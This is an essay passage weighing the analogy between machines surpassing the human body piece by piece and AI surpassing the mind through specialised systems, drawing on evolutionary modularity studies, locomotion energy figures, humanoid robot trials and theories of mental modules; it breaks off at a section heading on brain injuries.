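# General intelligence or separable abilities: the comparison of minds with bodies and machines

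## The argument from bodies and machines

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the human mind with the human body. Machines overtook the body one task at a time, and no single machine does everything a body does. Some writers infer that AI will overtake the mind in the same way, through many separate systems that each do one thing better than people, and that nobody will have to build a single machine with general intelligence. The inference matters to much of the debate about advanced AI, because both the hopes and the fears tend to concern one system that can do nearly everything people can do, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

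In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) observed that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun a person, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expected artificial minds to follow the same pattern, exceeding people in many respects, though "no one entity will do all we do better". Kelly was replying to forecasts that superhuman AI would soon take over, and used the comparison to dispute their assumptions that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness, and that people have general-purpose minds. Kelly's example is a squirrel, which remembers for years where several thousand acorns lie. No person can do that, but the squirrel combines this memory with other abilities that are much weaker than a person's.

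The physical half of the comparison has held up, though machines have since surpassed humans at more tasks. Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) reports that at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, against Bolt's 9.58, and another from the same firm cleared 2.88 metres in the high jump, against a human record of 2.45. In April, a humanoid had already won a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that three days after the first sprint record, a robot ran 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. It also quotes the *People's Daily* as saying that housekeeper and caregiver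 robots "are still in the pilot and validation phase". Similarly, Popa cites roboticists' view that folding laundry is much harder for a machine than sprinting along a track it already knows. One maker had lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the games, which helps with sprinting but has no obvious use in housework.

Others have made arguments similar to Kelly's. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing on Scott Aaronson's blog in 2022, asked why anyone would copy human intelligence in a machine, any more than a mechanical engineer would duplicate a human body, and predicted "just better and better gadgets". A LessWrong post, *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)*, quotes him calling AGI incoherent in the same way as a "general machine". The AI researcher François Chollet has drawn a related comparison with physical fitness. The fullest recent restatement, *AI Must Embrace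 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that evolution made people specialists and that specialists outperform generalists wherever resources are limited. It concludes that the AI that predicts protein structures should not also be the one that does the laundry.

### The steps of the argument

These writers share roughly the following argument, though none of them numbers the steps. "Bundle" here means a set of abilities that occur together in one system, whether or not they depend on each other.

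1. The human body is an evolved bundle. Running, lifting and fine handwork occur together in one animal, and natural selection produced them. This is an observation.
2. Engineers surpassed the body piece by piece, with separate devices, and no device does everything a body does. This is also an observation.
3. The human mind is an evolved bundle too. This is an observation if "bundle" has only the mild meaning above, and an inference if it means that the abilities can come apart.
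4. AI can therefore surpass the mind piece by piece, and nobody has to build a general intelligence. This is an inference, by analogy.

Most of the argument's problems are in the third step. The conclusion requires abilities that are largely independent, so that an engineer can build one without the others. This does not follow from the undisputed facts that people can do sums, recognise faces and plan a journey, and that evolution shaped the brain that does these things. A collection of parts can be like a bag of tools, where the hammer works on its own, or like a clock, where the mainspring alone cannot tell the time. Kelly's own picture of the mind is closer to the clock, with component modes of thinking that are "co-dependent, and co-created", like species in an ecosystem. Kelly also expected engineers to join different modes of thinking into larger artificial minds, so Pinker's world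 of gadgets is a step that Kelly did not take.

Some researchers reject the third step altogether. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports how Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, but called the human brain "extremely general" because in principle it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that people handle only a small fraction of all possible problems and do not notice the rest. Both statements could be true. That fraction may still contain nearly everything that anyone wants done, in which case the reply does little to show that human abilities are separate from each other.

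The fourth step also depends on an unstated assumption that whatever forced engineers to build separate devices applies to thinking too. A crane's heavy arm makes it useless for repairing watches. But examples of physical machines can't show whether a similar constraint forces a program that translates well to play chess badly, because that is a question about computation.

### Whether a mind can excel at everything

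Kelly argued that the analogy should hold because all things "made or born" obey the engineering maxim "You cannot optimize every dimension." A mind built to do everything would, like a Swiss army knife, be passable at many jobs, but specialised systems would beat it at each one. Kelly saw no evidence that thinking is exempt from this trade-off.

Even if the maxim is right, it does not imply Kelly's prediction that no one entity will outdo people at everything, because the maxim compares a general system with specialists, not with people. For any task, let *h* be an average person's score, *s* the best specialist system's score and *g* a general system's score. The maxim implies that *g* is lower than *s*, but the prediction requires *g* to be lower than *h* on at least one task. If *h* < *g* < *s* on every task, the general system scores below the best specialist on each task and still outscores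 the average person on all of them.

In chess, the gap between *h* and *s* is wide. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. They offer this as evidence that people are specialists who happen to be bad at chess. But the width of the gap also means that a general system could devote a modest share of its resources to chess, lose to the best chess program and still beat Carlsen.

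*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes a similar point with baseball. Playing centre field takes several different skills: running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Yet every centre fielder in the major leagues is better than its author at all of them. So intelligence can have many dimensions, and one mind can still be ahead of another on every one.

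Kelly has a possible reply. In the same essay, he asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already at the limit of what is possible. If people were close to the limit on even one ability, *h* and *s* would be nearly equal for that ability, and a general system that had to compromise would fall below the human level on it. But this reply depends on how good people are at each particular ability, and the comparison with machines does not support it. Machines beat people by large margins at running and lifting, which suggests that people are not close to the limit there.

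### Three conclusions that writers run together

The fourth step can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that abilities can be separated in principle, so someone could build a system with one human ability and none of the others. This is already settled for some abilities, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic and nothing else. But it doesn't follow that every ability can be separated so completely. We can't tell from a calculator whether a machine could negotiate a contract well without understanding much else about people.

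A stronger conclusion is that separate systems will compete with general ones on quality and cost. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for this, saying that an AI that handles both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either. The claim is about engineering and markets, and it could be false even if every ability were separable. Customers might choose one general system if it were cheaper to build and maintain than a thousand narrow ones, just as they carry a phone instead of a camera, map and torch.

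The third conclusion is that nobody needs to build a general system, because a collection of separate systems could supply everything people want from AI. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). His model is made up of services, which are bounded tasks that an AI system performs on request with limited time and resources. Even if a general system is unnecessary, developers may still build one because it is convenient or because a rival might build it first.

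The history of machines supports the three conclusions unequally. It is very good evidence that physical abilities can be separated, and good evidence that specialised devices win at any one feat that engineers can define in advance. It is much weaker evidence that a collection of devices makes a general one unnecessary. After two centuries of engines, cranes and lathes, people still do most of the folding, tidying and caring, where the next movement depends on what happens to be in front of them. The teams in Beijing brought more than 2,000 machines with two arms and two legs, rather than separate appliances, and the organisers set some of them to work on household tasks and hotel service.

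### Tasks and functions

An intelligence can be divided by task or by function. Division by task separates the jobs it does, such as translating a letter or playing chess. Division by function separates the internal parts that many jobs share, such as memory or planning.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, describes intelligence as a system of interdependent subsystems. Some are specialised for skills in the outside world and others for jobs inside the system. He illustrates the second kind with the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen rather than serving specifically to catch prey. Removing it would stop the whole system, not just make the animal a slightly worse hunter.

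Another of Yudkowsky's examples quantifies this dependence. In it, an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurs independently in 20 per cent of a population. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Because parts that work only together will so rarely occur together by chance, Yudkowsky concludes that the genes for such a system usually have to become universal in a species. A body that evolved in this way has many specialised parts, but very few that would be useful on their own.

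Evidence that an ability can exist alone does not establish that a mind with several abilities keeps them in separate parts, or the reverse. A chess program with no grasp of language shows that a machine can do one job alone. It does not show that a human player, or an AI system that both plays chess and writes letters, keeps the two skills in separate places. Conversely, even if neuroscientists found that memory and planning sit in distinct regions of the brain, translation and chess would each still need both, and an engineer who wanted only the translator could not leave out the memory.

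A part that seems to serve one task may turn out to serve many. Yudkowsky mentions a brain region that researchers associated with recognising faces. Patients with damage there had other deficits as well, which led the psychologist Susan Carey to suggest that the region handles fine visual expertise in general.

Kelly's essay uses both divisions without distinguishing them. Its machines perform tasks such as running, lifting, cutting and calculating. The "species of cognition" that make up the mind are mostly functions, such as deduction, induction, short-term memory and long-term memory. The analogy needs the same kind of division on both sides, but the observations about machines support a division by task, while the description of the mind supports a division by function.

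### Why specialised AI looked likely

The comparison with bodies is only one reason to expect specialised AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, summarised the others in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said that most AI systems at the time were specialised, and that specialised systems performed better. Division of labour is also common elsewhere, among the cells of a body and the workers in an economy. Specialised systems might also be safer, which would give developers a reason to prefer them.

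The examples of cells and workers provide less support than they seem to. A heart muscle cell is a specialist, but it dies outside the body, so it is a poor model for a product that does one job on its own. Workers are a better model, but an accountant could have trained as a nurse. The economy gets its specialists by teaching trades to general learners, and AI developers might do the same. The safety argument gives people a reason to choose narrow systems, but it leaves open whether those systems would win if nobody cared about safety.

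In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel mentions recording the interview about a year before its release, so his remarks about existing systems refer to those of about 2019. Drexler's examples from the year before, one system that played go and others that played Atari video games, give an idea of what these systems were like.

Describing what has changed requires a few terms. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on hand-written rules. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts those weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of data, usually to fit the model for a particular job. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, for instance by operating a computer,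 with limited human supervision.

In 2019, developers who wanted a new ability usually trained a specialist system, one built for a single task or a narrow family of tasks. The leading systems are now general-purpose models, such as large language models, each of which can do many different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found that leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts, and answer PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts. It adds that such systems could not reliably do any of these things three years earlier. Garfinkel's first reason therefore no longer holds, and his second, that specialists perform better, needs checking again against the new models.

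The same experts call these models' abilities "jagged" because a model may excel on a hard benchmark and fail at something basic. That fits Kelly's view that intelligence is not one quantity. But the philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that jaggedness is poor evidence that the models lack general intelligence, because a very capable system of an unfamiliar kind could be expected to fail at some tasks that people find obvious. The paper also warns against inferring broad ability from an excellent score on a single kind of test, such as an IQ test.

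The line between specialist and general systems is hard to draw. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as their model case of a specialist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because a model trained to predict protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind to them, and design new molecules. Anyone who claims that specialists will outperform general systems therefore has to specify how narrow those specialists are.

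## Why bodies combine abilities and machines separate them

The human body combines many abilities, and engineers have surpassed it with separate devices. Whether minds will follow the same course depends on why bodies combine abilities and machines separate them. If animals combine abilities only because of constraints that engineers escape, the comparison gives reason to expect separate AI systems. If the abilities also rely on shared parts, separating them may be harder than the history of machines suggests.

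### What an organism cannot leave out

A wild hare has to find food, digest it, fight infections, heal its wounds, escape foxes and produce young, all with one body. A hare with superb legs but no gut would starve within days. Every ancestor of a living hare survived long enough to breed, so each had a working version of all these abilities. Natural selection therefore could not have perfected the legs first and added the gut afterwards. An engine does not have to work while it is being built, so an engineer can leave it in pieces for a year.

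Animals also have very few ways to exchange parts. Some sea slugs eat stinging animals and store the unfired stinging cells in their own skin, and hermit crabs live in the shells of dead snails. But an animal generally has to carry every part it may need, including those it seldom uses, and spend energy maintaining them. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest.

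Abilities that share a body can interfere with each other. Guillemots use the same wings to fly and to swim underwater, so flying takes them a great deal of energy. Penguins lost the ability to fly, and their short, stiff wings are much better for diving. Engineers avoid this compromise because they can build aircraft and submarines as separate machines.

A crane does almost nothing to keep itself going. Refinery workers make its fuel, mechanics replace its worn cables and a factory builds its successor. It resembles an arm more than an animal, since an arm can't feed or reproduce itself either. The mechanical equivalent of a whole animal would have to include the oil wells, repair shops and factories, along with the people who run them. So machines can be narrow partly because people, who are not narrow, look after them. The history of cranes and engines therefore gives little evidence of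 how a set of narrow devices would fare without that help.

These constraints explain why a hare's abilities occur together, but they don't show whether those abilities depend on each other. A hare needs both legs and eyes, but an engineer can build a camera without legs. Mental abilities might be separable in the same way. For example, a developer can leave hunger out of a program that never has to eat, though this doesn't settle whether a capable machine needs anything like evolved drives.

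### Where evolution divides labour

Evolution produces specialists when something else keeps them alive. Human red blood cells are so specialized for carrying oxygen that they have lost their nuclei and therefore can't divide. Nerve cells depend on a constant supply of sugar and oxygen from the blood. These cells can be this specialized because the bloodstream delivers what they lack, and because nearly all the cells in a body share the same genes. A muscle cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but it helps keep alive the egg or sperm cells that do. Cancer occurs when a line of cells multiplies at the expense of the others.

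One set of genes has to produce all these types of cell. According to *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, this need could itself cause genes to evolve into fairly independent groups. Suppose a plant's genes already produce the right pattern of activity in the root, but the leaf now needs a different pattern. If every gene influences every other, a mutation that helps the leaf will probably damage the root. Separate groups reduce this interference. The process can happen in an unchanging environment, as long as the body's parts have different jobs.

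Ant colonies divide labour between whole animals. Some turtle ants have soldiers that block the nest entrance with their broad, flat heads. Some honeypot ant workers hang from the nest ceiling and store liquid food for the colony in their swollen abdomens. Neither kind of ant could live for long alone, but nestmates bring them food. Most workers are daughters of the queen, so they pass on many of their genes by helping her to breed.

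Specialisation in cells and ants therefore relies on delivery that takes few resources and on a shared interest in reproduction. Engineers get both much more easily, because machines have no offspring to compete for and computers can send each other text or images using almost no resources. This favours separate AI services, since much of what stops a hare from digesting food for other animals doesn't apply to them. But the specialists in a colony depend on its other members. Foragers fill a honeypot ant with food and hungry nestmates drain it, and the ant would be useless to an animal that wanted only the storage.

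### When evolved networks become modular

Even within one body, abilities may be in nearly separate parts or thoroughly mixed together. Biologists call a brain, or a network of genes that regulate each other, modular if it contains clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Engineers like modular designs because they can repair or replace one part without disturbing the others. Evolution cannot plan ahead in this way, so researchers have used simulations to find out when it produces modules anyway.

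In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits on a computer. A program repeatedly made random changes to a population of circuits and let those that came closest to a target function leave more copies. When the target stayed the same, the circuits usually ended up tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched between two targets every 20 generations. Both targets required a circuit to check whether *x* differs from *y* and whether *z* differs from *w*. One required the answer "true" if both pairs differ, and the other required "true" if either pair differs.

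Under these conditions, the circuits developed a module for each check. After a switch, evolution could keep both modules and rewire the connections between them, whereas a non-modular circuit needed more extensive changes. The result depends on the goals changing in this orderly way. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that under a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its fitness but make its modules less distinct. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later worked through a simple case mathematically and found that such changes in goals can also greatly speed up evolution.

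It isn't clear how often natural environments behave like these targets. Researchers looked for the effect in bacteria and reported that species from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, the chemical reactions that keep a cell alive. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* disputes that finding.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a different explanation, that modules arise because connections such as nerve fibres take material to grow and energy to run, and long ones delay the signal. They evolved small networks with eight inputs, like the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as objects, and each network had to detect whether both sides contained one. The program scored each network on all 256 possible patterns and gave the better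 networks more offspring, with random mutations.

Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials in which selection depended only on correct answers, and 50 in which it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all their connections. They applied this second pressure only 25 per cent of the time because performance mattered more. Each trial lasted 25,000 generations. Unlike Kashtan and Alon, they never changed the goal.

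A score called *Q* measured each network's modularity. A program divides the network into groups and compares the share of connections that fall inside the groups with the share expected by chance. A network of two equal groups with no connections between them would score 0.5. The networks that evolved under a penalty for connections scored 0.42, and the others scored 0.18. The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56 per cent of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without it.

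The median network evolved with a connection cost also performed better, answering every pattern correctly, while the median network without one answered 98 per cent correctly. Clune and colleagues then gave perfect networks a new goal, in which an object on either side was enough. Networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When the goals were switched in the opposite order, the medians were 12 and about 220 generations. The researchers also found many non-modular networks with perfect scores, which helps to explain why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs also cause networks to evolve a hierarchy, in which smaller modules combine into larger ones.

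Brains face the same pressure. Several studies that Clune and colleagues cite suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring in nervous systems close to a minimum, so it would be surprising if the human brain had no modules at all. But this supports the bundle argument less than it seems to, because the network is divided by function and removing a module doesn't leave a useful product. The module for the left half of the retina can't do the task the network evolved for, which takes both halves and a part that combines them. Clune and colleagues also tried a problem that depends on all eight inputs at once, detecting whether any four pixels are on. Penalizing connections still increased modularity there, but to a lower level than on the divisible problem. How far an ability separates depends partly on the structure of the task, and real tasks rarely divide as neatly as a retina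 with two halves. These networks are also tiny compared with a brain, so they are better evidence about the causes of modularity than about how modular a human brain is.

### What each machine gives up

The benefits and drawbacks of separation are easy to measure in physical machines. One common measure is the energy needed to move a kilogram one kilometre. S. S. Wilson's *Bicycle Technology* (1973) gives about 0.75 kilocalories (3.1 kilojoules) for a person on foot and about 0.15 kilocalories (0.6 kilojoules) for a cyclist. The biologist Vance Tucker's *The Energetic Cost of Moving About* (1975) likewise found walking and running very inefficient compared with flying, swimming and cycling.

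The figures for engines depend on which mass is counted. A car that weighs 1,400 kilograms with its driver and burns 7 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres uses about 2.3 megajoules per kilometre, since a litre of petrol contains about 33 megajoules. That is 1.7 kilojoules per kilometre for each kilogram moved, roughly half the figure for walking. But if only the 70-kilogram driver is counted, it is 33 kilojoules per kilogram, more than ten times the figure for walking.

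An airliner involves a similar trade-off. The table compares it with the other travellers, assuming that it weighs 68 tonnes in flight, carries 150 passengers of 70 kilograms each and burns 3 kilograms of kerosene per kilometre, with each kilogram supplying 43 megajoules. The table also assumes a 14-kilogram bicycle. All figures are approximate, and those for birds vary widely with size and conditions.

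| Traveller | Kilojoules per kilometre, for each kilogram on the move | Kilojoules per kilometre, for each kilogram of traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Person cycling | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Car with driver only | 1.7 | 33 |
| Airliner with 150 passengers | 1.9 | 12 |
| Pigeon-sized bird, flapping | 5 | 5 |
| Wandering albatross, soaring | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A cyclist uses the same muscles as a walker but goes several times faster, with about a fifth of the energy over the same distance. However, the cyclist can't step over a fallen tree or climb a ladder without getting off. Cars and airliners go faster and farther and carry more, but they don't save energy, and they need fuel that someone else has to extract and refine. A car can't climb stairs. An airliner can't land on a branch as a pigeon does, because it needs a long runway and has to keep moving to stay in the air.

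Birds still hold the record for energy-efficient flight, according to the research group AI Impacts, which compared albatrosses and butterflies with a range of aircraft. An albatross hardly flaps. It locks its wings open and takes energy from the difference in wind speed between the sea surface and the air above. The long, narrow wings that allow this also make take-off difficult in calm weather. So evolution, like engineers, produces specialists, but even an albatross has to find its own fish and raise its own chick.

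### Wheels need roads

Part of the bicycle's advantage comes from the road. On asphalt, the force needed to keep a car tyre rolling is around 1 per cent of the weight on it, while in loose sand it can exceed 20 per cent. A walker also loses some efficiency on sand, but can cross boulders, where a wheel is useless.

This helps explain why no large animal has wheels. Blood vessels and nerves can't easily cross a joint that spins freely, which would make a living wheel hard to grow and maintain. Rotation did evolve in bacteria, many of which swim with a tiny rotary motor. But even if an antelope could grow wheels, they would be of little use without roads. People have abandoned wheels where roads were poor and there was a good alternative. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet describes how pack camels replaced carts across much of the Middle East for many centuries.

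Engineers remove boulders and bridge streams when they build a road, so a car does not need to be able to cross them. The road replaces part of the skill that a goat needs in its legs and brain to travel over rough ground. The comparison of a human body with a machine therefore leaves out the prepared environment, a large and expensive item that people had to build for the machine and have to maintain.

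Computer programs can benefit from prepared environments too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Much newer systems are less brittle, but a specialist's success at a well-defined task may still depend on the people who defined the task and kept everything else out.

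### How general the human body is

Chollet also compares bodies with minds but draws a different conclusion from Kelly's. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two methods of solving problems do equally well when their scores are averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore do better than chance only if it suits the problems it is applied to. Complete generality in this sense is impossible, but intelligences can still differ in how wide a range of problems they can handle and how efficiently they can learn to handle new ones.

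Physical fitness works in a similar way, according to Chollet. If researchers tested many people at sprinting, marathon running, swimming and basketball throws, those who did well on one test would probably tend to do well on the others. A statistician could then extract a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. But even the fittest person is suited to only a few environments, and would die at once on the surface of Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. People's scores can therefore show a general factor even though the human body is, on a wider view, highly specialised.

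Human bodies can do far more than evolution required of them. They evolved for life on the African savanna, yet people climb Everest, skydive and play basketball. Chollet argues that this is because evolution selects for adaptability, and that human thought follows "strictly the same pattern". People can learn linear algebra, which their ancestors never needed, but they have trouble multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and are practically helpless with puzzles in four dimensions.

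Chollet gives an example of how closely success can depend on the form of a problem. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. When there are few points, people quickly find nearly the best route, apparently by using the perceptual abilities that help them find their way around. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are very similar mathematically, but only finding the shortest route resembles something people do when they walk from place to place.

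How specialised this makes people depends on which tasks count. Humans would die almost anywhere in the universe, but almost nobody wants work done in places like Venus. The same objection applies to minds, as it did to Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people are specialists.

Chollet's parallel is also less exact than "strictly" implies, because much of what the body can do depends on things the mind invented. Climbers on Everest usually rely on bottled oxygen and always on warm clothing, and skydivers need parachutes to survive. People also use tools to extend their thinking. Someone who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their head can do it with a pencil, and a patient person with enough paper could in principle follow any computer program step by step. The body can't extend its own abilities this way, because it needs a mind to design the tools.

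The analogy is useful because it separates what a body does from how it does it. People use the same fingers, muscles and sense of balance for thousands of activities, most of them recent inventions, and have no body part dedicated to playing the piano or throwing a basketball. Engineers built separate devices to do some of the body's work, such as lifting and running, but the body does that work with shared parts. If minds resemble bodies, they may also consist of shared parts that people can put to new uses, which is much closer to a general ability than to a collection of separate devices.

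### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are a practical test of the comparison, since they are attempts to build one machine with the body's range of abilities. The case for them reverses the argument about roads. People have already built homes and factories to suit human bodies, with stairs, door handles at waist height and tools that fit a hand, and a robot of roughly the same shape could use all of these as they are. Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, says that taking steps, crouching and shifting the robot's centre of mass have all proved critical for realistic tasks that involve both moving around and handling objects.

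A humanoid robot has to keep its balance on two legs and can fall on somebody. On a flat factory floor, a pair of arms on a wheeled base does much of the same work and is more stable. A dishwasher cleans plates without anything like a hand, and the owner of a new warehouse can design the building around simpler robots. The case for a humanoid is therefore strongest where the tasks vary and the surroundings are expensive to change, as in an old house, and weak where a single task justifies its own machine.

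The argument about bodies is also separate from the argument about their controllers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes its models as an intelligence layer for "any kind of robot". If one trained model can run a humanoid, a fixed arm and a wheeled cart, physical constraints may keep the bodies specialised while the controller becomes general. Copies of the same program could operate a crane and a watchmaker's tweezers. At least for robots, this breaks the link between the second and fourth steps of the bundle argument, because needing separate devices doesn't imply needing separate minds.

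Google DeepMind released a new model for robots on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and written instructions and produces movements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes trials on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

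Google did not disclose how long the trials lasted, how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept up with the line, so it is hard to judge how close they came to ordinary factory work. If the 4 per cent failure rate applied to each bracket separately and a car needed ten brackets, the robot would complete only about two-thirds of the sets without a mistake. The trials also covered one narrow job in a well-prepared place, which is where a purpose-built machine has the best chance of competing.

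The same model's record is uneven across a wider range of tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that it closed the lid of a toolbox 93 per cent of the time, up from 0 for the previous model. It took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75 per cent of the time, up from 29. It swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 per cent of the time, up from 0, whereas a person who can close a toolbox can nearly always use a dustpan.

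Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) ran a more general test. It gave large language models, which were not built specifically for robots, control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with changes to the room, lighting, layout and task details.

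The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It made no mistakes in playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43 successes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing a package. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no attempt at loading the washing machine ended with any laundry in it.

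Washing machines and dishwashers are highly successful specialised machines, and both wash better than people do. People still have to load them, which can mean picking a crumpled shirt off a chair and getting all of it through a round door. The failures of general-purpose models at this task show that a very capable model can do worse at a household chore than at mathematics or music. Those failures may come mainly from poor touch and finger control, so they don't show that loading needs a mind like a person's.

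Some of the difficulty comes from how developers connect a model to a robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained for movement. Google also divided the work in its factory trial, where one model followed the overall sequence and another moved the arms and hands. Such robots divide work by function between a general planner and a more specialised controller, and neither would be much use alone for sorting brackets.

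Language models have nevertheless overtaken systems designed for robots on some measures. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them first and second on its index of robot control. On five benchmarks that Playground tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. The company adds that robots are still slow, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and the most capable systems are the most expensive. A factory that needs only one repeated movement might still prefer a cheaper, specialised system.

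Predictions about which chores will remain too hard for machines have not held up well. Believing that home robots were 15 years away, the roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. The robotics company XDOF has a harder set of 16 tasks for real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that the average success rate of OpenAI's models on these tasks rose from 19.6 to 41.2 per cent in two months. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which various models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

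## Whether the human mind is a bundle or a general ability

The bundle argument depends on human mental abilities being largely independent of each other. The two main kinds of evidence on this seem to conflict. Brain injuries can destroy one ability and leave others almost untouched, which suggests separate parts. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability.

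### Mental modules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of a mental module that the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave in his 1983 book of the same name, which made the idea famous. A module deals with one kind of subject matter. It works fast, usually within half a second, and automatically, so an English speaker can't hear English as mere noise. People have no conscious access to its intermediate steps, and its outputs are fairly simple, such as "dog" or "chair". It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a typical schedule in childhood. Most important to Fodor, a module is encapsulated, meaning that it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has just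 measured them.

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular and the rest of thought was not. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, along with Pinker, argued that the whole mind consists of modules, a view called massive modularity. They reasoned that human ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, they argued, so natural selection should have produced many of them. Cosmides and Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with a blade for each problem.

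To make this plausible for reasoning and planning, defenders loosened the definition of a module. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines modules by functional specialisation instead of encapsulation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who calls the mind "massively, but by no means wholly, modular", also lets modules share parts. This makes the theory easier to defend but less useful to the bundle argument, because if two modules share most of their parts, anyone who builds one has already built most of the other.

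The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the general arguments for massive modularity weak. A few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might have served human ancestors just as well as many separate devices. Natural selection also can't adjust every trait on its own. An animal's number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make its body symmetrical, and there are similar limits on enlarging one brain area without enlarging others. The direct evidence is weak too. Some researchers proposed a separate mechanism for reasoning about social exchanges, but people who have trouble with such reasoning also have other social difficulties.

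### What brain injuries separate

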